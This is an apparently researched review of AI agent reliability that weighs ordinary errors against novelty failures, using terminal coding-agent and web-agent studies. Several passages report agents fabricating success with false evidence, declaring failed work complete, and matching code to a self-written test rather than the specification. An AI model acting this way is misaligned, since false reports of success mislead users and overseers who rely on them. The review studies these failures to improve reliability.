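# Do ordinary errors or rare novelty failures cause most AI agent unreliability?

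## What separates an ordinary error from a novelty failure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps, receiving the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents write and test software, fill in web forms, look things up and operate desktop programs. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies its tools, memory and prompts. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together.

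Researchers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a check for success. The check may run a program's test suite or search a website's database for an order. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every thought, action and result. It can end with the agent reporting success even though the task failed. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

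Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 12 March that lands before noon. The agent calls a search tool, which returns nine flights, then sorts them by price and opens the page for the cheapest. The page lists an arrival time of 12:40, but the agent books the flight and reports success. The reservation exists, but the flight lands after noon, so the run fails. This is an ordinary error because booking flights is a familiar web task, the arrival time was on the page, and a model that can write software can tell that 12:40 is after noon.

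Now suppose the airline has moved to a booking system released after the model was trained. The "hold" command, which reserves a seat without payment on older systems, charges the card immediately on this one. The agent places a hold while it compares fares, which would have been sensible on any other system, and buys a ticket the user didn't want.

The 12:40 booking is an ordinary error, meaning a failure on a familiar kind of task that the agent has the knowledge and skill to do. The unwanted ticket is a novelty failure, caused by a situation that differs in a relevant way from those in the agent's training. Machine-learning researchers call these in-distribution errors and out-of-distribution failures, because they think of training examples as draws from a probability distribution. Every booking has a new combination of date, passenger and price, but those differences don't make it novel.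 A change in what one command means is a relevant difference because it greatly affects the task, even though it barely changes the screen.

The two definitions do not cover every failure. A model may fail at a familiar task because the task is too hard for it. Other runs fail because a server is down or the benchmark's check is faulty. A study that classifies every failed run as one of the two types will overstate how common at least one of them is.

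### Why the line is hard to draw

In the textbook case, a researcher knows the training and test distributions and compares them. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this comparison fails for large models.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a vast body of text, supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of instructions and responses, and later post-training may use people's preferences between answers. Each stage *k* has its own data distribution. Wang and colleagues count an input *x* as out-of-distribution for stage *k* if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability *p*ₖ(*x*) falls below some threshold *τ*ₖ. The input is out-of-distribution for the whole model if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. An input can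 therefore be familiar from one stage and new to another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the fine-tuning data. If the model then fails, it does so because it can't follow the instruction, not because it lacks knowledge about code.

The definition is precise, but applying it requires choosing a threshold, deciding which stages matter, and having the data. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their pretraining corpora, so outsiders can observe the distribution only in part or not at all. Even full access would not remove the difficulty, because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, the boundary between inside and outside the distribution becomes blurry when the training set is a large slice of the web.

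To be certain that an input is new to a model, researchers have had to use models whose training they can inspect. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. A model trained from scratch on those stories alone has seen almost no typos, so the researchers could control the novelty of a text by choosing what share of its words to give one typo each. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, checked that its test items were new, but only for open models with disclosed training data. Neither method transfers to the commercial agents that people deploy.

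A novel situation can also look familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, says that a model may appear robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goals, the interaction protocol or a hidden assumption shifts. The "hold" command is an example, because every word on the page would be common in the training data and only the rule behind "hold" has changed.

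### Four indirect tests

Nobody outside the developer can look up what an agent was trained on, so the evidence has to be indirect. The easiest way to get some is to run the same task again.

Two measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves on all *k* attempts. If attempts at a single task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three attempts. It has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding all three times.

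The gap between the two measures is informative because very different agents can have the same average. In this invented comparison, both agents solve 75% of tasks on a first attempt.

| | Success on one attempt | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A has a 75% chance on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Agent B always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

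Agent A can do nearly every task, but not reliably. Agent B is perfectly consistent, but it always fails a certain set of tasks.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) applied this reasoning to Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across everyday and professional software. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time, and 515 had mixed results. Lee argues that the mixed results show unreliability rather than a lack of ability, since the model, task and tools were the same in every run. The tool choices within those runs fit this interpretation. Lee compared them with the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families. On this measure, successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable halfway through but diverged later. One call to a tool outside the usual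 set raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be outside it.

Lee's counts imply that 782 failed runs came from mixed pairings and 4,455 from always-failing ones, so only about 15% of failures came from a model that also succeeded at the same task. That figure is a minimum, because an agent with a one-in-five chance of success will fail three times in a row about half the time and would then be counted as always failing. The models were also much weaker than current ones (the best solved 38.6% of the tasks), which enlarges the always-failing group.

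Success on another run is good evidence that the agent could do the task, but it doesn't prove that the situation was familiar, because an agent in an unfamiliar situation may guess correctly. Failing every time doesn't prove novelty either. An agent could misread "lands before noon" as "departs before noon" on every attempt, and that would still be an ordinary error. Sometimes the task itself is at fault. Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

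Failures can also be classified by whether the agent had the information it needed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels a failed run "insufficient context" when essential information is missing from the model's input, and "context miss" when the information is in the history but the agent overlooks it. The 12:40 arrival is a context miss. Such failures appear to be common in long runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a University of Oxford review of agent failures, describes tests in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed inside a longer history. The relevant information was still in the model's input, but the agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

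Overlooking information suggests an ordinary error, but the situation may also have been new. If the new booking system's manual was in the agent's input and stated that a hold charges the card, the agent had the information it needed but followed habits learned from older systems. A very long history may also be something the agent rarely met in training. Missing information is ambiguous too, because an agent can often ask for it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite NoisyToolBench, a test with incomplete user requests, where models tended to make up plausible values for the missing details when they could have asked a question. Assistants receive incomplete requests all the time, which suggests that this is an ordinary error.

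Both of those tests examine runs after the fact. An experimenter can do better by changing one condition, such as the wording of a request or the name of a tool, and holding everything else fixed. If the success rate falls over enough runs to rule out luck, the change caused the fall. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats stability under such changes as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistent behaviour, well-calibrated confidence and limited harm.

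What the drop in success means depends on what was changed. People have phrased flight requests in countless ways, so an agent that fails on a polite paraphrase is making something closer to an ordinary error. A failure on a tool that behaves as no earlier tool did is more likely to be a novelty failure. If success does not fall, the agent may have handled something new, or the altered version may have been in its training data. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations only when they know the training data, as in the TinyStories experiment.

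Finally, a researcher can give the agent the failed step alone. If the agent succeeds, it has the skill but has trouble using it within the larger task. The review by Albayaydh and colleagues finds this pattern in several places. On TravelPlanner, a test of multi-day trip planning that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 produced a complete valid plan 0.6% of the time but met individual constraints far more often. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the 0.6% figure matters less than the gap between its success on individual constraints and its success on whole plans.

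Testing a step on its own can mislead for two reasons. First, a combination can be new even when every part of it is familiar. Wang and colleagues call a difference along several axes at once a compositional shift, and treat it as a distinct form of novelty. Second, isolating a step makes it easier. An agent asked only whether a flight arriving at 12:40 lands before noon will surely answer correctly, but the question draws its attention to the one fact it overlooked during the full task.

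The researcher must also pick the right step. Bi and colleagues look for the decisive error, which they define as the failure that best explains the bad outcome. It need not be the first thing to go wrong, since capable agents often repair early slips. GPT-5.1, the best of the models they tried without their own diagnostic method, attributed failures with only 18.15% accuracy. When a study relies on a model to name the cause of each failed run, its percentages depend on how accurately the model can do this.

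Some combinations of tests are persuasive, though no single test is conclusive. If an agent usually completes a common task, had the information it needed in front of it, and performs the failed step correctly when asked, novelty is an unlikely cause. The strongest evidence for novelty would be an agent that reliably handles the old version of a system, repeatedly fails on the new one, and recovers as soon as someone explains what changed.

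### Three meanings of "dominate"

Even if every failure is sorted correctly, the claim that one kind dominates could mean three things. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 runs, with 90 ordinary errors and 10 novelty failures.

Ordinary errors outnumber novelty failures nine to one, but which kind does more harm depends on severity. If an ordinary error costs $20 of rework on average and a novelty failure costs $1,000, then in 100 failures the ordinary errors cost $1,800 in total and the novelty failures $10,000. These costs are invented, and ordinary errors could be the more expensive kind, since deleting the wrong folder is a familiar mistake. A success rate does not measure severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes the same criticism of average scores, which do not separate a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files.

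The remaining meaning concerns how much one kind of failure limits reliability after the other has shrunk. Suppose better training removes nine tenths of this agent's 90 ordinary errors per 1,000 runs but none of its 10 novelty failures. Removing the last nine ordinary errors as well would still leave the agent failing once in a hundred runs, which may be fine for drafting emails but probably not for paying invoices. Ordinary errors set a limit too, since an agent that handled every new situation perfectly but kept its 90 ordinary errors would fail on 9% of its runs.

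All of these figures depend on the work the agent receives. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers) and evidence gathered under those conditions. An agent that meets little novelty while handling routine refunds for one shop will meet more on the open web, and its mix of failures will change even if the agent itself doesn't.

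### What failure taxonomies record

Researchers have published many taxonomies of agent failures, but almost none classify failures by how familiar the situation was to the agent.

The Oxford review is the widest survey. Albayaydh and colleagues gathered 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks, listed every category of error that the papers named, and got more than sixty. They then merged and split these until each group matched a distinct part of the path from reasoning to action. Six clusters came out:

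- errors in calling tools and filling in their parameters
- failures of planning and of meeting several constraints together
- degradation over long tasks
- breakdowns of coordination between agents
- safety and security failures
- faults in the measurements themselves

The clusters group failures by where in its work an agent went wrong. Any of the first five could contain both the 12:40 booking and the unwanted ticket. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that their review is narrative rather than systematic, that they did not rerun any experiments, and that another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. They are somewhat reassured that independent taxonomies had arrived at similar divisions. That agreement supports the clusters as descriptions of where failures occur, but it does not show how familiar the situations were.

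*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, one of those independent taxonomies, from a study of seven frameworks in which several agents work together. MAST's 14 failure modes fall under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking or stopping. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement this high shows that people can recognize a premature stop, but it doesn't show whether they could agree on what was new to the model.

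Later schemes use different headings but have the same gap. Bi and colleagues sort ten failure modes by whether they appear in reasoning, control flow or action. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, divides six categories between decisions and execution. Pan and colleagues use four levels, from technical components up to networks of agents and their governance. Their scheme does include shifts in the data, but only as one of many ways a component can fail.

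The partial exception is the taxonomy in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026). One of its 65 types of failure is "Generalization Failure", which Li and colleagues assigned to 17 of 397 failures from the research literature and 1 of 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs.

We can't conclude from these data that novelty rarely causes trouble in practice. Li and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what each source makes visible and are not estimates of how common a failure is. People who file bug reports describe what broke, but they can't know whether the model's training data included anything similar. Each failure also receives only one type, the most specific that the evidence supports. If an agent sends the wrong argument to a tool released last week, the failure fits "Tool Misuse", and that label doesn't record that the tool was new.

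Li and colleagues point out that a failed tool call can look the same whether the agent invented an argument, the outside service was down, or the service returned garbage that the agent neglected to check, so their scheme records who or what was responsible. This is useful for excluding outages from the agent's errors, but it doesn't separate ordinary errors from novelty failures, because an invented argument is classified the same way whether the tool is ten years old or brand new. A more complete list of types wouldn't help either, since the existing types already fitted 68 of the 69 failures they tested from later papers.

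Separating ordinary errors from novelty failures therefore requires reinterpreting data that other people collected for other purposes. Some failures are fairly easy to classify. An agent that stops after doing two of the three things a user plainly asked for has very likely made an ordinary error, however the dataset labels it. Failures labeled "tool misuse" are much harder to classify, because the classification depends on how well the model knew the tool, which published trajectories seldom show.

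## Coding agents in a terminal: the causes of 1,184 failed runs

A July 2026 study of coding agents comes closer to separating the two kinds of failure than those taxonomies do, because its annotators recorded whether the agent already had the information that would have prevented its mistake. The agents controlled a computer by typing commands in a terminal. Their tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line jobs that checks the machine's state after each run.

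The researchers ran seven models (versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Devstral) in three scaffolds (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2), making 21 agents. They dropped runs that timed out or broke off, which left 1,794 of the 3,843 runs. Of these, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The best agent passed 45% of the time and the worst 19%.

Claude models drafted the labels. Two human annotators then independently reviewed each failed run and decided its labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 on the cause of failure. On timing, they had a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of at least 0.94.

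### When the runs went wrong

The annotators marked three moments in a failed run. The decisive error is the step that set the run on course to fail. The point of no recovery is the step after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign is the first output showing that something is wrong.

These moments can be far apart. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The move failed but printed no error. A successful `cd` also prints nothing, so the agent assumed the move had worked. By step 6 it had started building the site in the wrong folder, and it kept writing pages there for another 16 steps without an error. At step 23 it tried to add its work to the repository and got the message "not a git repository".

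The annotators judged that the agent made the decisive error at step 2 and could no longer recover from step 6 on, but the first visible sign came at step 23. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

The annotators chose step 6 as the point of "no recovery" because the agent never went back on its assumption after that. The label doesn't mean that recovery had become impossible, and nothing obvious prevented the agent from moving its finished pages into the repository at step 23.

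Most failed runs went wrong early. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Among runs that showed any visible sign of failure, the first sign came at about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. In 39% of runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

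The researchers also tried to catch failures during runs, using a monitor that read only the steps completed so far. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery. Giving the monitor the task's requirements raised the share of failures it caught at any point from 18.2% to 28.8%. The improvement was greatest where the agent had neglected a requirement (from 3% to 22%), probably because an agent that skips a requirement may do everything else normally.

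### What caused the failures

Each failed run received one cause, the reason for its decisive error.

| Group | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | False premise: acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Neglected specification: ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread output: misinterpreted a result or an error message | 4.4% |
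| | Ignored signal: carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action: acted before making a basic check | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap: lacked knowledge of the subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limit: chose a reasonable strategy but couldn't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Blocker outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
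| | Other | 0.6% |

In the study's main example of a false premise, an agent using Gemini had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and set the right permissions. The agent began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". This error means only that the `sudo` program is missing from the machine, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder.

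The result of the next command should have corrected this. The agent tried to create the folder without `sudo` and then, only if that succeeded, to create a user group with `sudo`. The only error was again "sudo: not found", which came from the second step, so the folder now existed. The agent still decided that it couldn't write to `/srv`. It built a substitute folder in its home directory, set the permissions there and checked them. The check passed because it covered only the permissions, not the location. Its output also listed the folder's owner as `root`, the administrator account, so the agent had apparently had full rights all along.

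### How many of these were ordinary errors?

Misuse of available information mostly fits the definition of an ordinary error, because the agent had the information it needed and, on a familiar kind of task, presumably had the skill to use it. Environment blockers and most capability limits fit neither definition. The two largest causes, knowledge gaps and false premises, are hard to classify.

Knowledge gaps aren't always novelty failures, because a model can fail to learn something that was in its training data. For example, it may not know an obscure option of a forty-year-old program, even though it trained on the manual. Many programs also print instructions on request. If the agent could have looked up the option but didn't, failing to check was an ordinary error.

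Failures classified as false premises can also result from novelty. An annotator would most likely put the unwanted ticket from the earlier booking example in that category, although a change in the booking system caused it.

The `sudo` run is hard to classify. On an ordinary Linux server, a user usually needs `sudo` to create a folder in `/srv`, but on the test machine the agent was already the administrator and `sudo` was missing. I'd call the mistake an ordinary error because stripped-down machines like this are common in software development and the error message showed exactly what was missing, though one could argue that an unfamiliar environment provoked it.

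The annotators did not record how familiar each situation was, so their figures give only a range for each cause. If novelty caused every false premise, ordinary errors would be only the other four kinds of information misuse, or 27.1% of failures. If novelty caused none of them, ordinary errors would account for 57.9%. Novelty's own share could be close to zero, or about 55% if every false premise and every knowledge gap came from an unfamiliar situation.

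The lower part of that range for novelty seems more plausible to me, because both of the study's detailed examples involve basic commands that any coding model has encountered many times. But two examples chosen for illustration are weak evidence about 1,184 runs.

Information misuse was the largest group for all 21 agents, with shares from 44% to 80%. The share also changed when the same model ran in a different scaffold, and for Claude it was 57% in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus2. The model's training was the same in both, so training alone can't explain which kind of mistake ended its runs.

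### Recovery and fabricated success

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. These recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts to recover.

Error messages and similar signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found a similar pattern when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on ServiceNow, a business software platform. It attributed the failures to a lack of progress on the task rather than to unreliable tools.

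In the July study, successful and failed runs differed in how they responded to error signals. Among successful runs, 92% reacted to at least one signal, against 37% of failed runs. (The 92% presumably refers to runs that received a signal, since only 74% did.) Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted only reactions before the point of no recovery, which a successful run never reaches. In failed runs, that point often came soon after the decisive error and before any visible sign of it, so many agents had little chance to react in time.

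Agents have difficulty recovering from errors even when trained to do so. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a method for training agents to recover and tests it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The trained agent recovered more often than before, but still from at most 32% of errors in every category except tool use.

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. In 24%, the agent kept trying to fix the wrong problem, and these attempts made up 39% of all steps taken after that point. In 28%, the agent ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in 15% it repeated the same approach.

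In the remaining 15%, the agent mainly fabricated success, claiming a result and backing it with false evidence. Fabrication occurred in 26% of all failures, including those where it accompanied other behaviour. In 84% of these cases it began at or after the point of no recovery, so the researchers treat it as a consequence of failure. The order may be less clear, because an annotator could take the fabrication itself as the sign that the agent had given up on recovering. Fabrication also makes a failure more harmful, since the user has no reason to look for a problem.

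### How far to trust the labels

An annotator who knows that a run failed can easily find a step to blame. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such judgments on 47 failed runs by a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They restarted the agent from many steps of each run and estimated the chance of success at each step by counting how often the agent then succeeded. A decisive error should make that chance drop.

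Four language-model judges had marked the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success did not drop. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, so no single error caused most of the decline.

This is a problem for any table that gives each failure one cause. The high agreement between the July study's annotators doesn't rule the problem out, because both may have been influenced by the same draft label from Claude. Still, the two studies used different tasks and labelled different errors (the first mistake in one, the decisive error in the other), so the 66% doesn't apply directly to both.

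On other points the experiment supports the July study. The largest drop in success rate came early, at a median of 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Shen and colleagues read four runs closely and found that the damage usually occurred when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. In one run, which looks very much like a case of a false premise, a file search at step 6 led the agent towards the wrong part of a program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none.

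The July study's researchers discarded more than half of the runs they collected, including those that timed out. This could hide some novelty failures, because an agent that doesn't understand an unfamiliar tool might keep trying until its time runs out. It could also hide ordinary failures, such as an agent repeating a command that has already failed.

Such loops turned up in a smaller audit. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, built 20 long programming tasks, each of which would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. No agent passed more than 16.7% of them. The researchers inspected 50 failed runs, mostly by the coding products Codex and Claude Code, and described three main patterns:

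- The agent hit an error, made a superficial fix, ran the same command again and repeated this until it reached the step limit.
- It blamed its code for a problem in the environment, then made edits that couldn't help.
- It broke features that already worked or forgot earlier constraints.

Simple coding errors rarely caused the failures. The audit doesn't count how often each pattern occurred, so it can't be used to confirm the July study's percentages, but mistaking an environment problem for a code problem is a kind of false premise.

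The benchmark also offers some evidence that the agents had more skill than their scores suggest. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks unaided. It passed 55.0% when it could see its test results and try again, and 58.3% when it had a human-written plan that contained no code details. Some of the help may have supplied missing knowledge, but the agent could evidently write most of the code once it knew what to aim for or what had gone wrong.

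### Newer agents

The models in the July study date from 2025. Audits of stronger models show whether unchecked assumptions are still a problem, but they use different tasks and categories, so their percentages can't show whether any one cause has become more or less common.

The largest study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 programming requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests checked the work after each request. Language models then labelled the causes of 4,787 failed requests. Breaking something that had worked accounted for 31%, unverified assumptions for 19% and missed requirements for 18%.

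A false premise can lead an agent to break working code. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change a feature it had added for an earlier request, but it could no longer see that conversation. It searched the project's history for behaviour it had to preserve, wrongly decided there was none, and redesigned the feature. Two tests from the earlier request then failed.

The agents checked their work, but often in the wrong way. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet a passing result barely lowered the failure rate, from 8.6% to 8.3%. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 75.3% of 263 failed runs by 12 models. In those runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a substitute, such as an internal component that the live program did not use.

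Newer agents also overlook evidence available to them. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models long sequences of engineering work, with two to four hours for each step. One agent, using Qwen 3.8 Max, reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written itself, even though a specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Another, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw an invalid value where the documentation required zero, accepted it because older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

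Only 12% of failed steps ran close to the time limit, so time was rarely the problem. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Some of these reports may be honest mistakes after a poor check, so they differ from the fabricated success in the July study, although the result for the user is similar.

Cuadron and Gupta also ran an experiment that helps identify ordinary errors. After a failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. Five models fixed 29% to 45% of their failures this way. The message contained nothing about the task or the mistake, so in those cases the agent already had enough knowledge and skill to succeed. Starting a fresh conversation without the message did not help.

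The failures that remained are harder to interpret. A second model judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests not to the agent but to hidden tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them. Other failures may reflect a lack of skill. In the experiments by Feng, Wu and colleagues, agents were told what was going wrong and had two chances to fix it, but only 15.4% of failed stages ended with everything working. On the nine of 61 tasks that none of the 12 models solved, about a third of the failures came from inconsistencies in how parts of a program handled shared data, compared with 2.6% on the other tasks. Keeping many parts consistent is a familiar problem in programming, so these failures look more like limits of capability than reactions to novelty.

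Cuadron and Gupta tested whether the models had seen the test projects' code in training by giving them the beginnings of passages and asking them to continue. Three Claude models reproduced between 14% and 19% of the passages almost word for word, so they had seen some of the code. If unfamiliar code were a major cause of failure, the models should have done clearly better on the projects they had memorized. Four Claude models did between 7 percentage points worse and 11 points better on those projects, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The uncertainty is large enough that a real benefit of ten points or more is possible. But nearly all the code changes in the benchmark were older than the models' training cutoffs, and the agents still left about half of the 20-request sequences unfinished or broken.

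## Web agents: what went wrong in 102 audited failures

Web agents operate a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling on pages designed for people. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues had people review the failures of one web agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The audit covers 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that hosts working copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, the code-sharing site GitLab and a map.

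The agent could take up to 25 actions per task. After each one, its scaffold compared the new page with what the agent had intended and updated a written memory of its progress. For 143 tasks the agent also received a short guide to the site, which named pages to open, fields to fill in and results to check, but not the answer. The agent completed 63 tasks and failed 102.

For each failure, the reviewers looked for the "first consequential error", the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing within its remaining actions. This is nearly the same as the decisive error in the terminal study. The reviewers then gave each run one main label.

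| Label | What the agent did | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Scrolled up and down without learning anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
| Unfinished exploration | Used all its actions before reaching the page it needed | 13 | 12.7% |
| Premature answer | Answered before it had the evidence or confirmation | 13 | 12.7% |
| Invalid action format | Wrote a command that the browser software couldn't run | 9 | 8.8% |
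| Incomplete form or edit | Left out a required entry, or didn't save or submit | 8 | 7.8% |
| Exact repetition | Repeated an action on an unchanged page | 7 | 6.9% |
| Wrong value or entity | Chose a similar but incorrect item, person, date or place | 6 | 5.9% |
| Click without effect | Clicked something that changed nothing, and didn't correct it | 4 | 3.9% |
| Search repetition | Kept searching without getting closer | 3 | 2.9% |
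| Unsupported guess | Gave an answer that the page didn't support | 3 | 2.9% |
| Navigation loop | Moved back and forth between pages | 2 | 2.0% |
| Other | | 2 | 2.0% |

These labels describe what the agent did, whereas the terminal study's labels, such as "false premise", gave a reason for it. The same label can therefore cover both an ordinary error and a novelty failure. Suppose an agent has to find out how many jackets a shop has in stock, and a reviewer records "scroll oscillation" because the agent keeps scrolling up and down the page. The agent may have scrolled past the number and missed it, which would be an ordinary error. Or the shop may show its stock only behind an unusual control that the agent doesn't recognize, so the agent scrolls because it has no better idea.

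Five of the labels probably describe ordinary errors: answering too early, leaving a form unsaved, picking the wrong person, guessing, and writing a faulty command after several correct ones. They cover 39 of the 102 failures (38%). In another 61 (60%), the agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of actions or clicked without effect. Carelessness or an unfamiliar page could have caused these failures.

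### The unfinished sales report

One failed task was to produce a February sales report from the shop's administration pages. The agent worked out the right period, entered the dates and recorded substantial progress in its memory, but stopped without running the report.

This looks like an ordinary error. Entering dates and then running the report is a standard sequence in business software, and GPT-5.5 completed the same task in a separate run without the guide, so it had the necessary skill.

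The guide may have contributed, though. Gan and colleagues found that guides could do harm when they left out the final confirmation, and they list this task among those that went wrong only with a guide. In a similar task, finding the shop's three best-selling products for January, the guide included steps to run the report and check that it had three rows. The agent succeeded with that guide and failed without it. If the February guide stopped at the dates, the agent followed incomplete directions when it should have noticed that it had no report.

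The memory was a poor safeguard against stopping early. In seven of the 102 failures, it showed the task as 100% complete. The reviewers also checked 40 failures in which the agent had used up all its actions. None of these runs ever reached a complete state, and their best progress averaged 56%.

### Did directions to the site help?

If agents fail mainly because they don't know a website, a good guide to it should prevent many of the failures. Gan and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with and without the guides, which partly tests this idea.

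The guides raised the number of completed tasks from 57 to 63. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guides and 14 only without them. If the guides had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time (p = .392). With a limit of 15 actions, the difference was smaller, at 58 against 61.

Only 22 tasks had no guide, so the agent had a guide in at least 80 of its 102 failures. This suggests that not knowing how to navigate a site was a minor cause of failure.

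But the evidence is weak, partly because some of the guides were bad. One sent the agent to a page for the wrong kind of access token, and another steered it towards the wrong café. Harm from bad guides could have cancelled out a real benefit from good ones. At least one guide helped too much and almost gave away the answer.

Each task also had only one run per condition, so luck could account for many of the changes. With the 15-action limit, two of the 22 tasks without a guide (9%) changed from success to failure or the reverse, although the agent had no guide in either run. Among the 143 tasks with a guide, 11 changed (8%).

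Gan and colleagues see stronger evidence in the number of actions. On the 20 tasks that the agent solved only with the guides, it averaged 8.9 actions with them and 15.0 without them. But this comparison is biased towards the guides, because it pairs 20 successes with 20 failures, and failed runs often continue until the limit.

The agent may also have already been familiar with these sites, leaving little for the guides to add. GitLab is widely used and publicly documented, and researchers have used WebArena for years. A small effect on these sites doesn't rule out a large one on a site the agent doesn't know.

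### Failures on the right page

*WebNavigator* (2026) offers a cleaner experiment. Its system gives agents a map of each site. Before any task begins, a program builds the map by clicking through the site and recording its pages and the routes between them. The agent then describes the page it needs, and the software finds it and takes the agent there.

On WebArena's forum, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 63.2% of tasks with a site map one level deep and 75.5% with one four levels deep. Only the map's depth changed, so knowing more of the layout helped. But every site has its own layout, and finding the right page is a normal part of using the web, so this improvement doesn't make the remaining errors novelty failures.

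Even with a map, the agent often failed after reaching the correct page. The researchers inspected WebNavigator's failures with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 58.7% occurred there, when the agent gave a wrong answer, missed a constraint or misjudged whether it had finished. Only 12.4% came from failing to find the page. Another 9.1% ran out of steps, and 19.8% came from faulty tasks or websites.

A map prevents navigation errors, so it raises the share of other errors. But agents without a map show a similar pattern. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tedious tasks for the WebArena sites, such as counting a user's posts across many forums. Depending on the site, GPT-5 reached the required page in 73% to 83% of tasks but completed only 44% to 61%.

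Many of the mistakes in between were ordinary. The agent ignored the dates when asked for the most active contributor to a project during 2021 and 2022. It checked only about half the pages before answering which project had the most open issues. People also missed instructions and miscounted on these tasks, and scored only 50.2%.

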